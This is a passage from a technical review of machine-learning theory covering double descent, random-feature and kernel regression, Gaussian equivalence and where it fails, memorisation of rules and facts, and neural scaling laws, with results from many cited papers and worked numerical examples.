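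d'Ascoli and colleagues found that whether it is better to average two networks or to double the features of one depends on the position of the threshold. If N = n/2, doubling the features puts the model at the peak, while averaging leaves the threshold where it is. When examples are very plentiful, doubling gains more. Averaging also takes less computation, because the work of inverting the matrix grows as N³, so two networks need twice as much as one, and a network of double the width needs eight times as much. In the case they plotted (n = d, with a strong signal), an ensemble of infinitely many networks with almost no penalty outperformed a single network with the best penalty at every width.

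Averaging over training sets also removes the peak, because the terms that become infinite there require both sources of randomness. Adlam and Pennington calculate that averaging over training sets is the better use of computation for wide networks, while averaging over features is better for narrow ones. Their calculation is only a rough guide to ordinary bagging, because it gives each network a new, independent training set, whereas bagging resamples the same examples.

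d'Ascoli and colleagues tested the prediction on five-layer networks that classified CIFAR-10 photographs, reduced to ten numbers per image and two classes. Multiplying the network's output by a large constant kept the training lazy. With a constant of 100, the error of 20 averaged networks was roughly flat beyond the threshold, which came at about 30 units per layer. With a constant of 10, which lets the weights move further, the averaged error dipped near the threshold and then rose with width. Random features show no such rise, and the experimenters suggest that feature learning was helping the narrower networks.

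### More examples and longer training

The least-squares formulas depend on the number of examples n as well as on p, so the test error must also peak as n changes. With p fixed at 100, raising n from 50 to 90 increases the error due to noise from 1.0τ² to 10τ², and raising n further to 200 brings it back down to 1.0τ².

Bodin and Macris (2021), in *Model, sample, and epoch-wise descents*, calculated the test error of random-feature regression throughout training by gradient descent with very small steps. Without a penalty, the output weights along a direction with eigenvalue s cover a fraction 1 − e^(−st) of the distance to their final values by time t. A direction with a tiny eigenvalue therefore does not fit its share of the noise until about time 1/s, so the peak at N = n forms late. With n = 3d and an activation like the ReLU, stopping between t = 1 and t = 10 gave a lower error near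 the threshold than training to the end. The error there dipped shortly before the spike appeared.

In another case, with N fixed at 2d and an almost linear activation function, the test error peaked twice as n varied, at n = d and at n = N. Nearly linear features have only d strong directions, just enough to fit n = d examples, and the weak nonlinear part supplies the remaining directions. The first peak also formed earlier in training, as expected for directions with larger eigenvalues.

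A peak over training time is harder to produce. Bodin and Macris found one at N = 2n with noisy labels, large random starting values for the output weights and a small λ. The peak was long and low, and the error took exponentially longer to fall again. This is probably partly because half of the weight directions don't affect the training predictions when N = 2n, so only the ridge penalty can erase the random starting values in those directions. Bodin and Macris assume without proof that the relevant quantities settle to fixed values in high dimensions and that Gaussian equivalence holds, but their simulations agree with the formulas.

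### Peaks in trained networks

In their 2019 paper, Belkin and colleagues reported double descent for random cosine features fitted to 10,000 MNIST digits, for two-layer networks and for ensembles of decision trees, none of which is a deep network. Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues then tested deep networks in a large set of experiments, which Bodin and Macris summarise. Nakkiran's group trained convolutional networks, residual networks and transformers, used several CIFAR data sets and two optimisers, and found peaks in test error as they varied the number of weights, the number of examples and the length of training. The peak over training time appeared in a ResNet-18, a residual image network, trained on CIFAR-10. They also found that label noise makes double descent more pronounced, which fits Adlam and Pennington's result that noise adds a second infinite term to one already present.

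The evidence for language models is weaker. In *Double Descent as a Lens for Sample Efficiency*, Fraij and Dauncey (2025) trained 12-layer transformers of many widths on Tiny Shakespeare, a text of about 302,000 training tokens (word fragments). Some models predicted the next token, and others were diffusion models, which restore masked tokens. The test loss peaked at a width of about 400 for the next-token models and 600 for the diffusion models, but the peaks appeared only after 21 and 33 passes through the text, respectively. After 50 passes, the loss stayed high at larger widths, with no pronounced second descent. When training stopped at the best moment for each width, there was no peak. The best next-token model then reached 6.58 bits per token after 18 passes, at a width of 432, which is close to the width that gave some of the worst results with longer training.

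Fraij and Dauncey take the width at which the test loss peaks to be the interpolation threshold, but measurements of how much a transformer can store cast doubt on this. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-type models on random data, which they could only memorize, and found that the models store about 3.6 bits per weight. The Shakespeare tokens contain at most 4.7 million bits, because each token is one of 50,257 possibilities, so 1.3 million weights should be enough to store them. By the usual count, a 12-layer transformer of width 400 has over 20 million weights, excluding its token table. The storage rate varies with the set-up, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) gives only 0.78 bits per weight for a family of small transformers, but even at that rate 6 million weights would be enough. The peak at width 400 therefore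 probably has more to do with how quickly wide networks fit the text than with how large a network must be to fit it at all.

*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that double descent generally does not appear in studies of how language models and vision transformers improve with size, and suggests that early stopping and stochastic gradient descent may be why. Limited storage capacity may be another reason. At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with 1.5 billion weights can hold about 675 megabytes. Large language models typically train on far more text than they could store, which would keep them below the threshold. On present evidence, the peak occurs in deep image classifiers trained for a long time, especially on noisy labels, but matters little in practice for large language models.

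### Does the peak depend on how one counts?

The horizontal axis of a double descent plot is usually the number of weights. Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023) argue in *A U-turn on Double Descent* that this axis often combines two different ways of enlarging a model. Their clearest example is Belkin and colleagues' experiment with decision trees, in which a single tree grew more leaves until it could grow no further, and the parameter count could then increase only by averaging more trees. When Curth and colleagues varied only the number of leaves, the test error followed an ordinary U or levelled off, while adding only trees lowered it. The second descent began exactly where the experiment switched from adding leaves to adding trees, and they could move or remove the peak by switching earlier.

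For random features, the change happens implicitly once N exceeds n. The ridgeless solution is then the same as ordinary least squares on n combinations of the features, those along which the training inputs vary. Extra features improve these combinations without adding fitted weights. Curth and colleagues separated the two effects by fitting only a chosen number of the leading combinations. They could then move the peak to other values of N or produce several peaks, including in models that never fit their training data exactly.

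They also propose a better measure of size, the effective number of parameters. Least squares, trees and boosting all predict with a weighted sum of the training labels, where the weights depend on the new input. The effective number of parameters is n times the sum of the squares of those weights, averaged over new inputs. For a method that averages the k nearest neighbours, it equals n/k. When test error is plotted against this number, the double descent curves become U-shaped.

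In the least-squares example with n = 100, the effective number of parameters is 102 at p = 50, 1,000 at p = 90, 101 at p = 200 and 11 at p = 1,000. By this measure, a model with 1,000 raw parameters is much simpler than one with 90. But for a linear method, the effective number is also the noise part of the test error multiplied by n/τ². Plotting the test error against it therefore means plotting the error partly against itself, and a model with a large noise error must appear at the far right.

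The objection does not remove the peak. Someone who adds features to a random-feature model will still meet it at N = n, and Curth and colleagues describe their account as complementary to the exact formulas. They leave deep networks to future work. The argument is harder to make there, because widening a network's layers involves no visible change of method at the threshold. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) demonstrates double descent in a ResNet-18 and a linear model, and attributes the second descent to larger models being more compressible while fitting the training data about equally well. This is close to Curth and colleagues' conclusion that complexity falls as the parameter count rises. The disagreement is mostly about whether such a curve contradicts classical statistics. Statisticians had good reason to miss the second descent, because they traditionally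 measured the error on new labels at the training inputs. Curth and colleagues show that no second descent can occur in that setting, since an interpolating model just repeats the old label at each input.

### Learning a rule and its exceptions together

In all of this work, fitting the noise is at best harmless. Yet some tasks require memorisation. An English speaker needs both the rule that turns "jump" into "jumped" and the exception that the past tense of "go" is "went". *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) introduces a solvable model of learning both. The inputs x are Gaussian. With probability 1 − ε, an example follows a rule, and its label is the sign of w*·x for a fixed teacher w*. With probability ε it is a fact, and its label is +1 or −1 at random. The learner cannot tell which examples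 are facts.

During training, the facts are equivalent to label noise, but the learner is also scored on how well it memorises them. A good learner needs a low test error, which is the fraction of new inputs it labels differently from the rule, and a low memorisation error, which is the fraction of training facts it labels incorrectly.

Farné and colleagues used the replica method to find both errors in the proportional limit for a linear classifier, for random features and for kernel methods, which correspond to unlimited features. The kernel matters only through the ratio of its nonlinear remainder μ∗² to its linear part μ₁². Solving their equations for squared error, with 10% facts and 2.2 examples per dimension, gives:

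| Learner | μ∗²/μ₁² | Facts missed at the best penalty for the rule | Test error with λ → 0 | Facts missed with λ → 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 0 | 24% | 22.9% | 20% |
| Erf kernel (a smooth step) | 0.09 | 17% | 22.1% | 0 |
| ReLU kernel | 0.36 | 1.3% | 21.2% | 0 |
| Best kernel | 0.94 | 0 | 20.8% | 0 |

At the best penalty, all four have a test error of 20.8%, close to the Bayes-optimal learner's 20.1%. They learn the rule equally well but differ greatly in how many facts they keep.

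The linear part of a kernel learns the rule, and the nonlinear remainder stores the facts. The remainder affects almost only the similarity of an input with itself, so the learner can correct its answer at one training input and leave its answers at new inputs nearly unchanged. These local corrections close a fraction μ∗²/(λ + μ∗²) of the gap between the linear part's prediction and the training label. When the penalty λ is zero, they close the whole gap. A linear classifier cannot make such corrections, so it can store a fact only by changing the rule it has learned.

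The remainder also acts as a built-in ridge penalty on the linear part, so a larger remainder is not always better. At the ideal ratio, π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1, this built-in penalty equals the best penalty for learning the rule. Kernels with a smaller remainder need an explicit penalty to learn the rule as well as possible, and that penalty keeps them from memorising all the facts. Kernels with a larger remainder memorise every fact but learn the rule less well. For the hinge loss, which penalises only examples on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it, no kernel reaches both optima at once, though some come close.

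A model with finitely many features can recall the facts perfectly only if it is large enough to interpolate. For squared error without a penalty, it reaches that size at N = n, where the test error on the rule peaks. Features beyond that point lower the test error while recall stays perfect. Farné and colleagues found that the trade-off between recall error and test error quickly approaches the kernel's as N grows.

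Even with spare capacity, the test error for squared loss eventually falls only as 1/√(n/d), for every kernel and every fixed penalty, whereas the Bayes-optimal error falls as 1/(n/d). Numerical solutions suggest the same slow rate for the hinge loss. It is not known whether any network can reach the faster rate and still memorize the facts.

Farné and colleagues tested this trade-off on photographs. The rule was to tell cats from dogs, and the facts were pictures of automobiles with random labels. Kernel regression showed a similar trade-off, although the kernel that was best for the rule differed from the one that was best with no penalty. They then trained convolutional networks on 6,144 images, 1,228 of them automobiles, froze the learned features and refitted only the output weights with different penalties. With random features, the penalty that gave the lowest test error left a substantial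 share of the facts misclassified. Training a two-layer network reduced both the test error and the error on the facts. With the features of a four-layer network, the output weights that were best for cats and dogs still gave every automobile its assigned label.

The experiment does not show that depth was the reason. Its task is also easier than the solved model's in one respect, because the facts all come from a visibly different class. A network that learns features can therefore separate them from the rule examples. In the Gaussian model, nothing about an input indicates whether its label is a fact.

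## Replacing random features by Gaussian variables, and when that fails

Bodin and Macris needed Gaussian equivalence to follow random-feature regression through training, and most solutions of the model for losses other than squared error depend on it too. In its precise form, the claim is that, in the proportional limit, the training and test errors stay the same if one replaces each feature σ(wₖ·x/√d) with

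μ₀ + μ₁(wₖ·x/√d) + μ∗zₖ,

where the zₖ are independent standard Gaussian variables, drawn afresh for every example. Each feature becomes a constant, plus a linear function of the input, plus noise. For the ReLU, the expression is 0.40 + 0.50(wₖ·x/√d) + 0.30zₖ.

The input x determines the true features exactly, so they contain no noise. The noise term replaces the curved part of the activation function, which is too complicated for the learner to exploit when n is only proportional to d.

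### Why the replacement works

The replacement has to preserve the covariances between features. If t is the cosine of the angle between wⱼ and wₖ, the true features j and k have covariance

μ₁²t + μ₂²t² + μ₃²t³ + …,

where μ₂ and μ₃ are the coefficients of the quadratic and cubic parts of σ, scaled so that each Hermite polynomial has variance 1. When j = k, t is 1 and the sum is μ₁² + μ∗², which is also the variance of the replacement. For two different features, the replacement keeps only μ₁²t.

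Each omitted term is tiny, since t is of order 1/√d, but an N × N matrix has a great many of them. A matrix of random entries of size ε has a largest eigenvalue of order ε√N. For the linear terms this is √(N/d), which doesn't shrink as d grows, so they have to stay. For the quadratic terms it is √N/d. With d = 1,000 and N = 2,000, the two values are 1.4 and 0.04. (The average of t², which is 1/d, only shifts the constant part slightly.)

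The test error depends on the features only through the model's output, a weighted sum of N weakly dependent terms. By the central limit theorem, this sum and the teacher's w*·x/√d are nearly jointly Gaussian. Matching covariances is therefore enough, even though the features themselves are far from Gaussian (a ReLU feature, for instance, is zero for half of all inputs).

The theorem fails if a few terms dominate the sum. For example, a model that puts all its weight on one ReLU feature has the output of a single ReLU unit, which is not Gaussian. Goldt, Mézard and colleagues (2019) therefore impose a balance condition in *Modelling the influence of data structure on learning in neural networks*. Roughly, the learned weights must not line up too closely with the weights that generate the features.

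### Swapping one example at a time

This argument has a gap because the central limit theorem applies to output weights chosen independently of the features, but the fitted weights depend on the features of every training example. Hu and Lu (2020), in *Universality Laws for High-Dimensional Learning with Random Features*, closed the gap for a broad class of problems.

The proof starts with the true features of all n examples and replaces them with the Gaussian version one example at a time. To measure the effect of one swap, it compares the models fitted before and after the swap with a third model fitted without that example. The third model's weights are independent of the missing example, so the central limit theorem applies. Each swap changes the typical training error by about N^(−3/2), up to logarithmic factors. Since n is proportional to N, all the swaps together change it by about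 1/√N, which vanishes as N grows.

Showing that the test errors also agree takes another step. Hu and Lu add two small terms to the training objective, each proportional to one of the overlaps that determine the test error. The training errors of the two models still agree with these terms added, so their derivatives with respect to the size of each term also agree. These derivatives give the overlaps. The argument assumes that the derivatives have well-defined limits in the Gaussian model.

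Hu and Lu's proof covers Gaussian inputs, Gaussian feature weights, labels that depend on one direction of the input, and a strongly convex penalty such as a ridge penalty with λ > 0. The loss must be convex and smooth, like the squared and logistic losses, which excludes the hinge loss. The activation function must be smooth and odd, meaning that σ(−z) = −σ(z), which excludes the ReLU. Hu and Lu regarded the last condition as a limitation of their method, and they also simulated the ReLU. With d = 200 and n = 600, the true features, the Gaussian version and the theoretical curve gave nearly the same errors, both for ReLU regression and for classification with the tanh activation and logistic loss.

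### Classification and structured inputs

Unlike ridge regression, logistic regression, the standard method for two-class problems, has no explicit solution. With Gaussian features, however, the replica method reduces any convex loss to a few equations for the overlaps. A student and teacher that both answer with a sign disagree on a fraction

(1/π) arccos(R/√(ρQ))

of new inputs, where ρ, Q and R are the variances of the teacher's and student's outputs before the sign and their covariance. A correlation of 0.9 between the two outputs gives an error of 14%.

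Gerace, Loureiro and colleagues (2020), in *Generalisation error in learning with random features and the hidden manifold model*, derived such equations for regression and classification together. They found that logistic regression with almost no penalty also has a double descent, but its peak comes where the features first allow a flat boundary to separate the two classes, not at N = n. Separating the classes takes fewer features than fitting n numbers exactly; about n/2 are enough even for random labels. Simulations with d = 200 and n = 600 matched the predicted errors closely. The equations also explain an earlier observation that orthogonal feature weights approximate kernels better than independent ones.

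The same equations apply to inputs with more structure than independent Gaussian numbers. Most arrangements of pixels look like static, and the recognisable images occupy a small, curved part of the space. Goldt and colleagues cite estimates that MNIST digits, with 784 pixels, vary in only about 14 dimensions, and CIFAR10 photographs, with 3,072 numbers each, in about 35. Their hidden manifold model imitates this. It draws a hidden vector c of d independent Gaussian numbers and computes N visible ones,

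xᵢ = f(Fᵢ·c/√d),

where the vectors Fᵢ are fixed and f is a nonlinear function. The label depends only on c, but the learner sees only x.

This is the random-feature formula with the variables renamed. The hidden vector replaces the input and the visible numbers replace the features, so one calculation solves both models. By Gaussian equivalence, the visible input acts like a linear function of c plus noise, although the model adds no noise. The vectors Fᵢ can form a fixed orthogonal pattern or come from a trained image generator instead of being random, as long as the balance condition holds.

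Goldt and colleagues used the model to follow small two-layer networks trained on a stream of new examples. Gaussian equivalence is easier to justify in this setting because the current weights are independent of the next example. A single run with N = 10,000 and d = 100 followed the predicted curves closely. The ratio d/N is 0.01 in that run and about the same for CIFAR10, but the theory requires d itself to be large, and 14 or 35 dimensions may be too few.

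### Tests on real images

In *Learning curves of generic features maps for realistic datasets with a teacher-student model*, Loureiro, Gerbelot and colleagues (2021) asked whether the equivalence extends to real images and to features of any kind, including learned ones. They proved formulas for the training and test errors of a Gaussian model in which the teacher and the student use different features with arbitrary covariances, and conjectured that the formulas also hold for many non-Gaussian data sets.

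Applying the formulas to ridge regression on real data requires the covariance matrix of the features, the average product of each feature with the label, and the average squared label. Loureiro and colleagues measured all of these on the entire data set. The formulas don't require identifying a specific teacher, because every linear teacher that reproduces all the labels leads to the same prediction.

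| Images and task | Training loss | Error measured | Agreement with theory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, odd or even digit | squared | squared | close |
| Fashion-MNIST, clothes worn above or below the waist | squared | squared | close |
| Artificial images resembling CIFAR10, labelled by a network | logistic | share misclassified | close |
| MNIST, odd or even digit | squared | share misclassified | poor |
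| CIFAR10 in greyscale, animal or not | logistic | share misclassified | poor |

The squared-error test on MNIST used the raw pixels, 1,953 random features, 1,953 outputs of the scattering transform (a fixed set of image filters), and the kernel that random features approximate. The Fashion-MNIST features came from a three-layer network with 2,352 units per hidden layer, trained for 0, 5, 50 and 200 passes through the data. The predicted curves followed the measured ones in both tests, including the position of the peak.

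Gaussian variables can predict the squared error of ridge regression even when the features are not Gaussian, because this error depends on the data only through the covariances of the population and of the training sample. Random matrix theory shows that, in high dimensions, the relevant properties of sample covariances are nearly the same for many distributions. The share of misclassified images depends on more than covariances, and on MNIST the Gaussian prediction failed for it even though the fitted weights were the same as in ridge regression.

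The theory failed on CIFAR10 even though it had succeeded on similar artificial images. A generator network made each of those images from 100 Gaussian numbers, and a separate network trained on real CIFAR10 supplied the labels. On the real photographs, the model's outputs did not have the predicted distribution, especially in the tails. Loureiro and colleagues left open whether a better choice of teacher would improve the match.

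Even for squared error, the predictions became worse as n approached the size of the data set. In a task with 7,000 images of the digits 8 and 9, the theory predicted zero error near n = 7,000, but the measured error levelled off above zero. The theory predicted zero because the calculation treats the 7,000 images as the whole population, and a linear rule can fit all their labels exactly. The method requires labels for far more images than the model trains on, so it is more useful for checking the theory than for forecasting performance.

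### Predicting the test error from the training data

Wei, Hu and Steinhardt (2022) avoided that requirement in *More Than a Toy*. Their features for each image are the derivatives of a residual image network's output with respect to all its weights. Linear regression on these features approximates lazy training of the whole network, and is a reasonable stand-in for ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, the regression misclassified 6.7% of test images, compared with 4.3% when they trained the whole network further. On Food-101, a set of food photographs, the corresponding error rates were 21.3% and 15.3%.

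If κ is the larger ridge penalty that a shortage of examples effectively creates, the test error of ridge regression is approximately

(κ/λ)² × training error,

and one can estimate κ from the training inputs, because 1/κ is close to the average of 1/(λ + sᵢ), where the sᵢ are the n eigenvalues of their table of similarities divided by n. Take ordinary Gaussian inputs with half as many examples as dimensions and λ = 1. Then κ = 2.41, and the test error is 5.8 times the training error. Statisticians had proposed the same estimate in 1978, for other reasons, under the name generalised cross-validation.

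Wei and colleagues tested it on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Flowers-102 and Food-101, using networks of 18 to 101 layers and many values of n and λ. More than 90% of the predictions were within 0.09 of the measured squared error, in both absolute and relative terms. The largest discrepancies occurred when λ was very small. The correlation between predicted and measured errors was at least 0.979 on each data set. An estimate based on the size of the fitted weights, as in many worst-case bounds, was negatively correlated with the measured error on all five data sets, because the weights grew while the error fell.

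Wei and colleagues also used the theory to study pretraining, the practice of first training a network on a large general data set. They found that the features' variation was spread over more directions after pretraining, although one might expect pretraining to simplify the features by concentrating it in fewer. But the labels also depended more on the directions of greatest variation, and this effect outweighed the first.

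Their proof assumes that the inverse matrix in the ridge formula behaves as it would for Gaussian features, not that the features themselves are Gaussian. Nobody can verify this directly for photographs, but measurable consequences of this assumption agreed with one another. The results are therefore strong evidence for Gaussian predictions of squared error, including for features from deep networks. They do not bear on the share of images misclassified, which Loureiro and colleagues predicted incorrectly.

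### When examples and features grow as d²

A similar failure occurs even when the inputs are Gaussian. When N is proportional to d², √N/d no longer shrinks, so the quadratic part of the activation function can't be treated as noise. If n is also proportional to d², the learner has enough examples to use that quadratic part. Extending the Gaussian model by replacing every quadratic polynomial of the input with its own independent Gaussian variable makes the covariances match again. However, *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it* (Wen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows that the extended model can still predict the errors incorrectly.

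In their simplest example, the features are all the quadratic polynomials (xᵢ² − 1)/√2 and xᵢxⱼ. A weighted sum of these can be written as (xᵀBx − tr B)/√2, where B is a symmetric d × d matrix and tr B is the sum of its diagonal entries. In the coordinates given by the eigenvectors of B, the sum becomes

b₁(G₁² − 1)/√2 + b₂(G₂² − 1)/√2 + … + b_d(G_d² − 1)/√2,

where the Gᵢ are independent standard Gaussian variables and the bᵢ are the eigenvalues. If all the eigenvalues are small, the central limit theorem makes the sum nearly Gaussian. If one of them dominates, the sum has the shape of a squared Gaussian, known as a chi-squared variable.

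Suppose that the target is ((u·x)² − 1)/√2 for a single direction u of length 1. Its matrix has one eigenvalue equal to 1, and the rest are zero. Ridge regression learns a fraction α of this target plus a remainder whose eigenvalues are all small, so its prediction on a new input has the form

α(G₁² − 1)/√2 + sG₂,

where G₁ = u·x and s is the size of the remainder. The Gaussian model puts an ordinary Gaussian variable with the same mean and variance in place of (G₁² − 1)/√2. But the true variable never falls below −0.71 and is positive for only 32% of inputs, whereas the Gaussian one is positive for half of them. The two models agree on the squared error, which depends only on means and covariances, but in general they disagree on other measures.

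A target with random coefficients does not have this problem. Its matrix B has d eigenvalues of comparable size, the largest about 2/√d, or 0.28 when d = 50. The average fourth power of the target, once scaled to variance 1, is a good test of the difference. It is 3 for a Gaussian, 15 for the single-direction target and about 3.5 for the random one at d = 50. For polynomials of a fixed degree, a theorem shows that the distribution becomes Gaussian exactly when this number approaches 3.

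Wen and colleagues compared the two kinds of target in simulations with ReLU features, d = 50, n/d² = 0.5 (1,250 examples) and λ = 10⁻³. Both targets had a constant, a quadratic and a cubic part, and each part was the same size in both targets. The parts depended only on u·x in one target and had random coefficients in the other. The 0–1 loss in the table is the share of inputs misclassified.

| Training loss | Test loss | Target along one direction | Target with random coefficients |
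| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| squared | squared | equivalence holds | equivalence holds |
| squared | 0–1 | fails | holds |
| hinge | squared | fails | holds |
| hinge | 0–1 | fails | holds |

The Gaussian model predicts the same errors for both targets, so it is wrong about at least one of them whenever their measured errors differ. The equivalence also fails when the model is trained with the hinge loss, even if it is tested with the squared loss, because the fitted weights then depend on more than the covariances.

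The model also fails to predict when the features can separate two classes. In simulations with d = 50 and n/d² = 0.45, the measured threshold differed clearly from the Gaussian prediction when the labels depended on one direction.

The pattern resembles the one on MNIST, where the theory predicted the squared error but not the fraction of images misclassified. The causes may differ, because digits are not Gaussian to begin with. Another possible cause is that images form clusters. Wen and colleagues cite a 2023 result that replacing several Gaussian clusters with a single Gaussian of the same covariance can give the wrong test error when the labels are related to the clusters.

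### Keeping a few variables non-Gaussian

Only a few variables cause the failure, so Wen and colleagues leave those as they are and replace the rest. For a target along one direction u, and feature weights wₖ of length 1, their conditional Gaussian model replaces feature k with

μ₀ + μ₁(wₖ·u)(u·x) + μ₂(wₖ·u)²((u·x)² − 1)/√2 + a Gaussian part.

The Gaussian part is independent of u·x and represents everything in the feature that does not come from u·x alone. The middle terms preserve the exact relation between u·x and its square. The ordinary Gaussian model loses this relation because it replaces the two with independent variables. Preserving it is unnecessary in the proportional limit, because each (wₖ·u)² is of order 1/d and N of them have a combined effect of order √N/d.

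If the target depends on s directions, the model keeps those s variables and their s(s+1)/2 quadratic combinations. Fixing their values for every example leaves a Gaussian problem that existing methods can solve, and the number of equations depends on s but not on d. The predictions agreed with the simulations for both targets and all four pairs of losses, and they gave the correct threshold for separating two classes. If no part of the target depends on individual directions, as with random coefficients, the conditional model reduces to the ordinary one.

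Wen and colleagues prove that the conditional model gives the correct training error when n and N are proportional to d². Like Hu and Lu's proof, theirs swaps examples one at a time, but it does so in two rounds with an intermediate model between them. It assumes Gaussian inputs, a smooth convex loss, a penalty that shrinks very slowly if at all, and a polynomial activation function whose linear coefficient gets smaller as d grows. In classification, the labels must also contain some noise. The test error result requires a smooth test loss and further conditions on the curvature of the training loss and on the limit of the conditional model.

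The theorems therefore do not cover the simulations with the ReLU, the hinge loss and the 0–1 loss, and the agreement there is only numerical evidence. If n and N grow even faster, for example as d³, the model must also keep higher-degree polynomials. Wen and colleagues leave that case to a companion paper.

It is hard to know which version applies to a real data set such as MNIST, because its size can be treated as a multiple of either d or d².

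## Scaling laws and weak teachers in random-feature models

One way to avoid choosing between d and d² is to stop comparing n with the input dimension. Any set of random features has principal components, which are uncorrelated directions ordered by how much the features vary along them. The variance along direction j is called its strength, sⱼ. These strengths and the share of the target along each direction are enough to estimate the test error. Theorists have used this description to study two observations about large models. Their error falls as a power of the amount of data and of the model's size, and a strong model can outperform the weaker model that labelled its training examples.

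### From feature strengths to a power law

Suppose that direction j carries a share j^−(1+β) of the target, and that n examples are enough to learn the first n directions and no others. The error that remains is the sum of the other shares, which is close to an integral:

(n+1)^−(1+β) + (n+2)^−(1+β) + … ≈ n^−β/β.

With β = 0.5 this is 2/√n, or 0.2 for 100 examples and 0.063 for 1,000. Multiplying the amount of data by ten divides the error by about 3.2, whatever the starting amount.

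The assumption that a model learns n directions from n examples follows from the effective penalty κ that arises when data are scarce. Ridge regression learns a fraction sⱼ/(sⱼ + κ) of the target along direction j, which is close to one when sⱼ is much larger than κ and close to zero when it is much smaller. In the ridgeless limit with plenty of features, κ is the value that makes these fractions add up to n. For strengths sⱼ = j^−2, the sum is close to π/(2√κ). Setting this equal to n puts the cut-off, where sⱼ = κ, at about j = 0.64n.

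The cut-off is gradual, but this usually changes only the constant in front of the power law. It can also change the exponent when the target is concentrated on the strongest directions. If sⱼ = j^−α, the error is of order κ², or n^−2α, even in the first direction, so the exponent cannot exceed 2α.

Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022), in *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, found that the strengths of the principal components of CIFAR-10 photographs, and of Wikipedia text converted to lists of 768 numbers, follow an approximate power law from about the tenth component onwards, over a few orders of magnitude. Independent Gaussian inputs have equal strength in every direction, and linear regression on them shows no scaling law.

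### Which resource runs out first

A model with N features can represent only N directions. In the ridgeless limit, the exact equation for κ is

s₁/(s₁ + κ) + s₂/(s₂ + κ) + … = the smaller of n and N,

so the error falls roughly as that smaller number to the power −β. A model with 1,000 features and a million examples does about as well as it would with unlimited data. Further examples hardly help, whereas ten times as many features would divide the error by 3.2 (for β = 0.5).

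Maloney and colleagues conclude that N and n should grow in proportion, with a little regularisation to avoid the peak at N = n. Measurements on language models are mixed. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues found a larger exponent for data than for model size, which implies that the model should grow faster than the data. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues trained for longer on more text and found equal exponents, as in the solvable model. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the calculation counts features rather than weights, and Maloney and colleagues caution that it may not carry over to networks that learn their features.

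The activation function also matters. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, but a linear map of their pixels can produce at most 3,072 independent directions. When Maloney and colleagues passed 15,000 of the images through random ReLU features, the power law continued past 3,072, up to the number of features or images, whichever was smaller. The ReLU also made the decay slightly slower, so the exponent was slightly smaller.

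In their model, M hidden Gaussian variables with power-law strengths generate each input. The scaling law holds only while M is much larger than both N and n. When they wrote, no language-model experiment had shown a scaling law breaking down in this way.

### The effect of noisy labels

With noise of variance τ² in the labels, learning m directions adds an error of about τ²m/n, so it no longer pays to learn as many as possible. The total,

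m^−β/β + τ²m/n,

is smallest when the share of the last direction learned, m^−(1+β), equals τ²/n. The best m therefore grows as n^(1/(1+β)), and the error falls as n^(−β/(1+β)). For β = 0.5 the exponent drops from 0.5 to 0.33, and ten times the data divides the error by only 2.2. The ridge penalty controls m, so it has to be chosen to suit n.

The 2024 formula of Defilippis and colleagues makes this rigorous, because it holds for any list of strengths. Under their conditions, the measured error differs from the formula by a small relative amount, roughly 1/√n + 1/√N up to logarithmic factors. An absolute bound would be of little use for finding exponents, because the error itself tends to zero.

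*Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* restates exponents from earlier work. With noisy labels and β no larger than α, the number of features needs to grow only as n^(1/(1+β)), where n is the number of training examples. For β = 0.5 and a million examples, that is about 10,000 features, ignoring constants. If β is at most 2α, no other method can achieve a better exponent over all targets of this kind.

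### When the features adapt

The error also falls as a power of training time, with its own exponent. Gradient descent takes a time of about 1/s to learn a direction of strength s, so by time t it has learned about t^(1/α) directions, and the remaining error is of order t^(−β/α).

Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024), in *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws*, analysed a model trained in a single pass through fresh data. With frozen features, its error is the sum of t^(−β/α), N^−β (for β up to 2α) and two terms that come from the finite number of features and the randomness of each batch. They then let the features adapt, but training can only strengthen useful combinations of the N initial features and cannot produce anything outside their span.

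If the ratio q = β/α is at least 1, adapting the features does not change the exponents. If q is less than 1, adapting them raises the training-time exponent from q to 2q/(1 + q), which is nearly double when q is small.

A rough argument gives the same number. Fitting direction j exactly takes a squared weight of j^−(1+β)/sⱼ, or j^(α−1−β), and the sum over j diverges when q is below 1. In a two-layer linear network, larger weights in one layer make the other learn faster, so training keeps accelerating. If τ is the time a frozen model would need to reach the same point, the speed grows as τ^((1−q)/2). Then τ grows as t^(2/(1+q)), and the error, τ^−q, falls as t^(−2q/(1+q)).

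The labels in Maloney and colleagues' model are random linear functions of the hidden variables, which makes α equal to 1 + β and q always less than 1. For β = 0.5 and α = 1.5, balancing the model-size and training-time terms gives:

| What grows | Error with frozen features | Error with adapting features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Features, N | N^−0.5 | N^−0.5 |
| Training time, t | t^−0.33 | t^−0.5 |
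| Computation, C = N × t | C^−0.2 | C^−0.25 |
| Best N for a given C | C^0.4 | C^0.5 |

Spectra measured on real data sets mostly correspond to q below 1, so the improvement should be visible in practice. Earlier experiments had found that networks that learn features on real data improve faster with computation than the frozen theory predicts. On the same image tasks, Bordelon and colleagues found that the new exponents matched the measured improvement more closely. They calculated these exponents from each network's kernel before training, rather than fitting them to the results. No comparable prediction exists for large language models, and Simon and colleagues list predicting scaling laws as an open problem.

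In all of these models, the power law in the error comes from a power law already present in the initial features. *Scaling Laws from Sequential Feature Recovery* (Wortsman Zurich, Tabanelli and colleagues, 2026) derives a power law in the error without one in the initial features. Each input consists of d independent Gaussian numbers. The target combines many hidden features, each a random polynomial of degree k in the input. Hidden feature i enters the target through its square, with weight i^−γ. The learner uses n examples to form a large matrix from the inputs and labels, whose leading eigenvectors reveal the hidden features. The rest of the matrix behaves like noise of size √(dᵏ/n), so feature i can be recovered only when i^−γ exceeds the noise, which requires about dᵏi^(2γ) examples.

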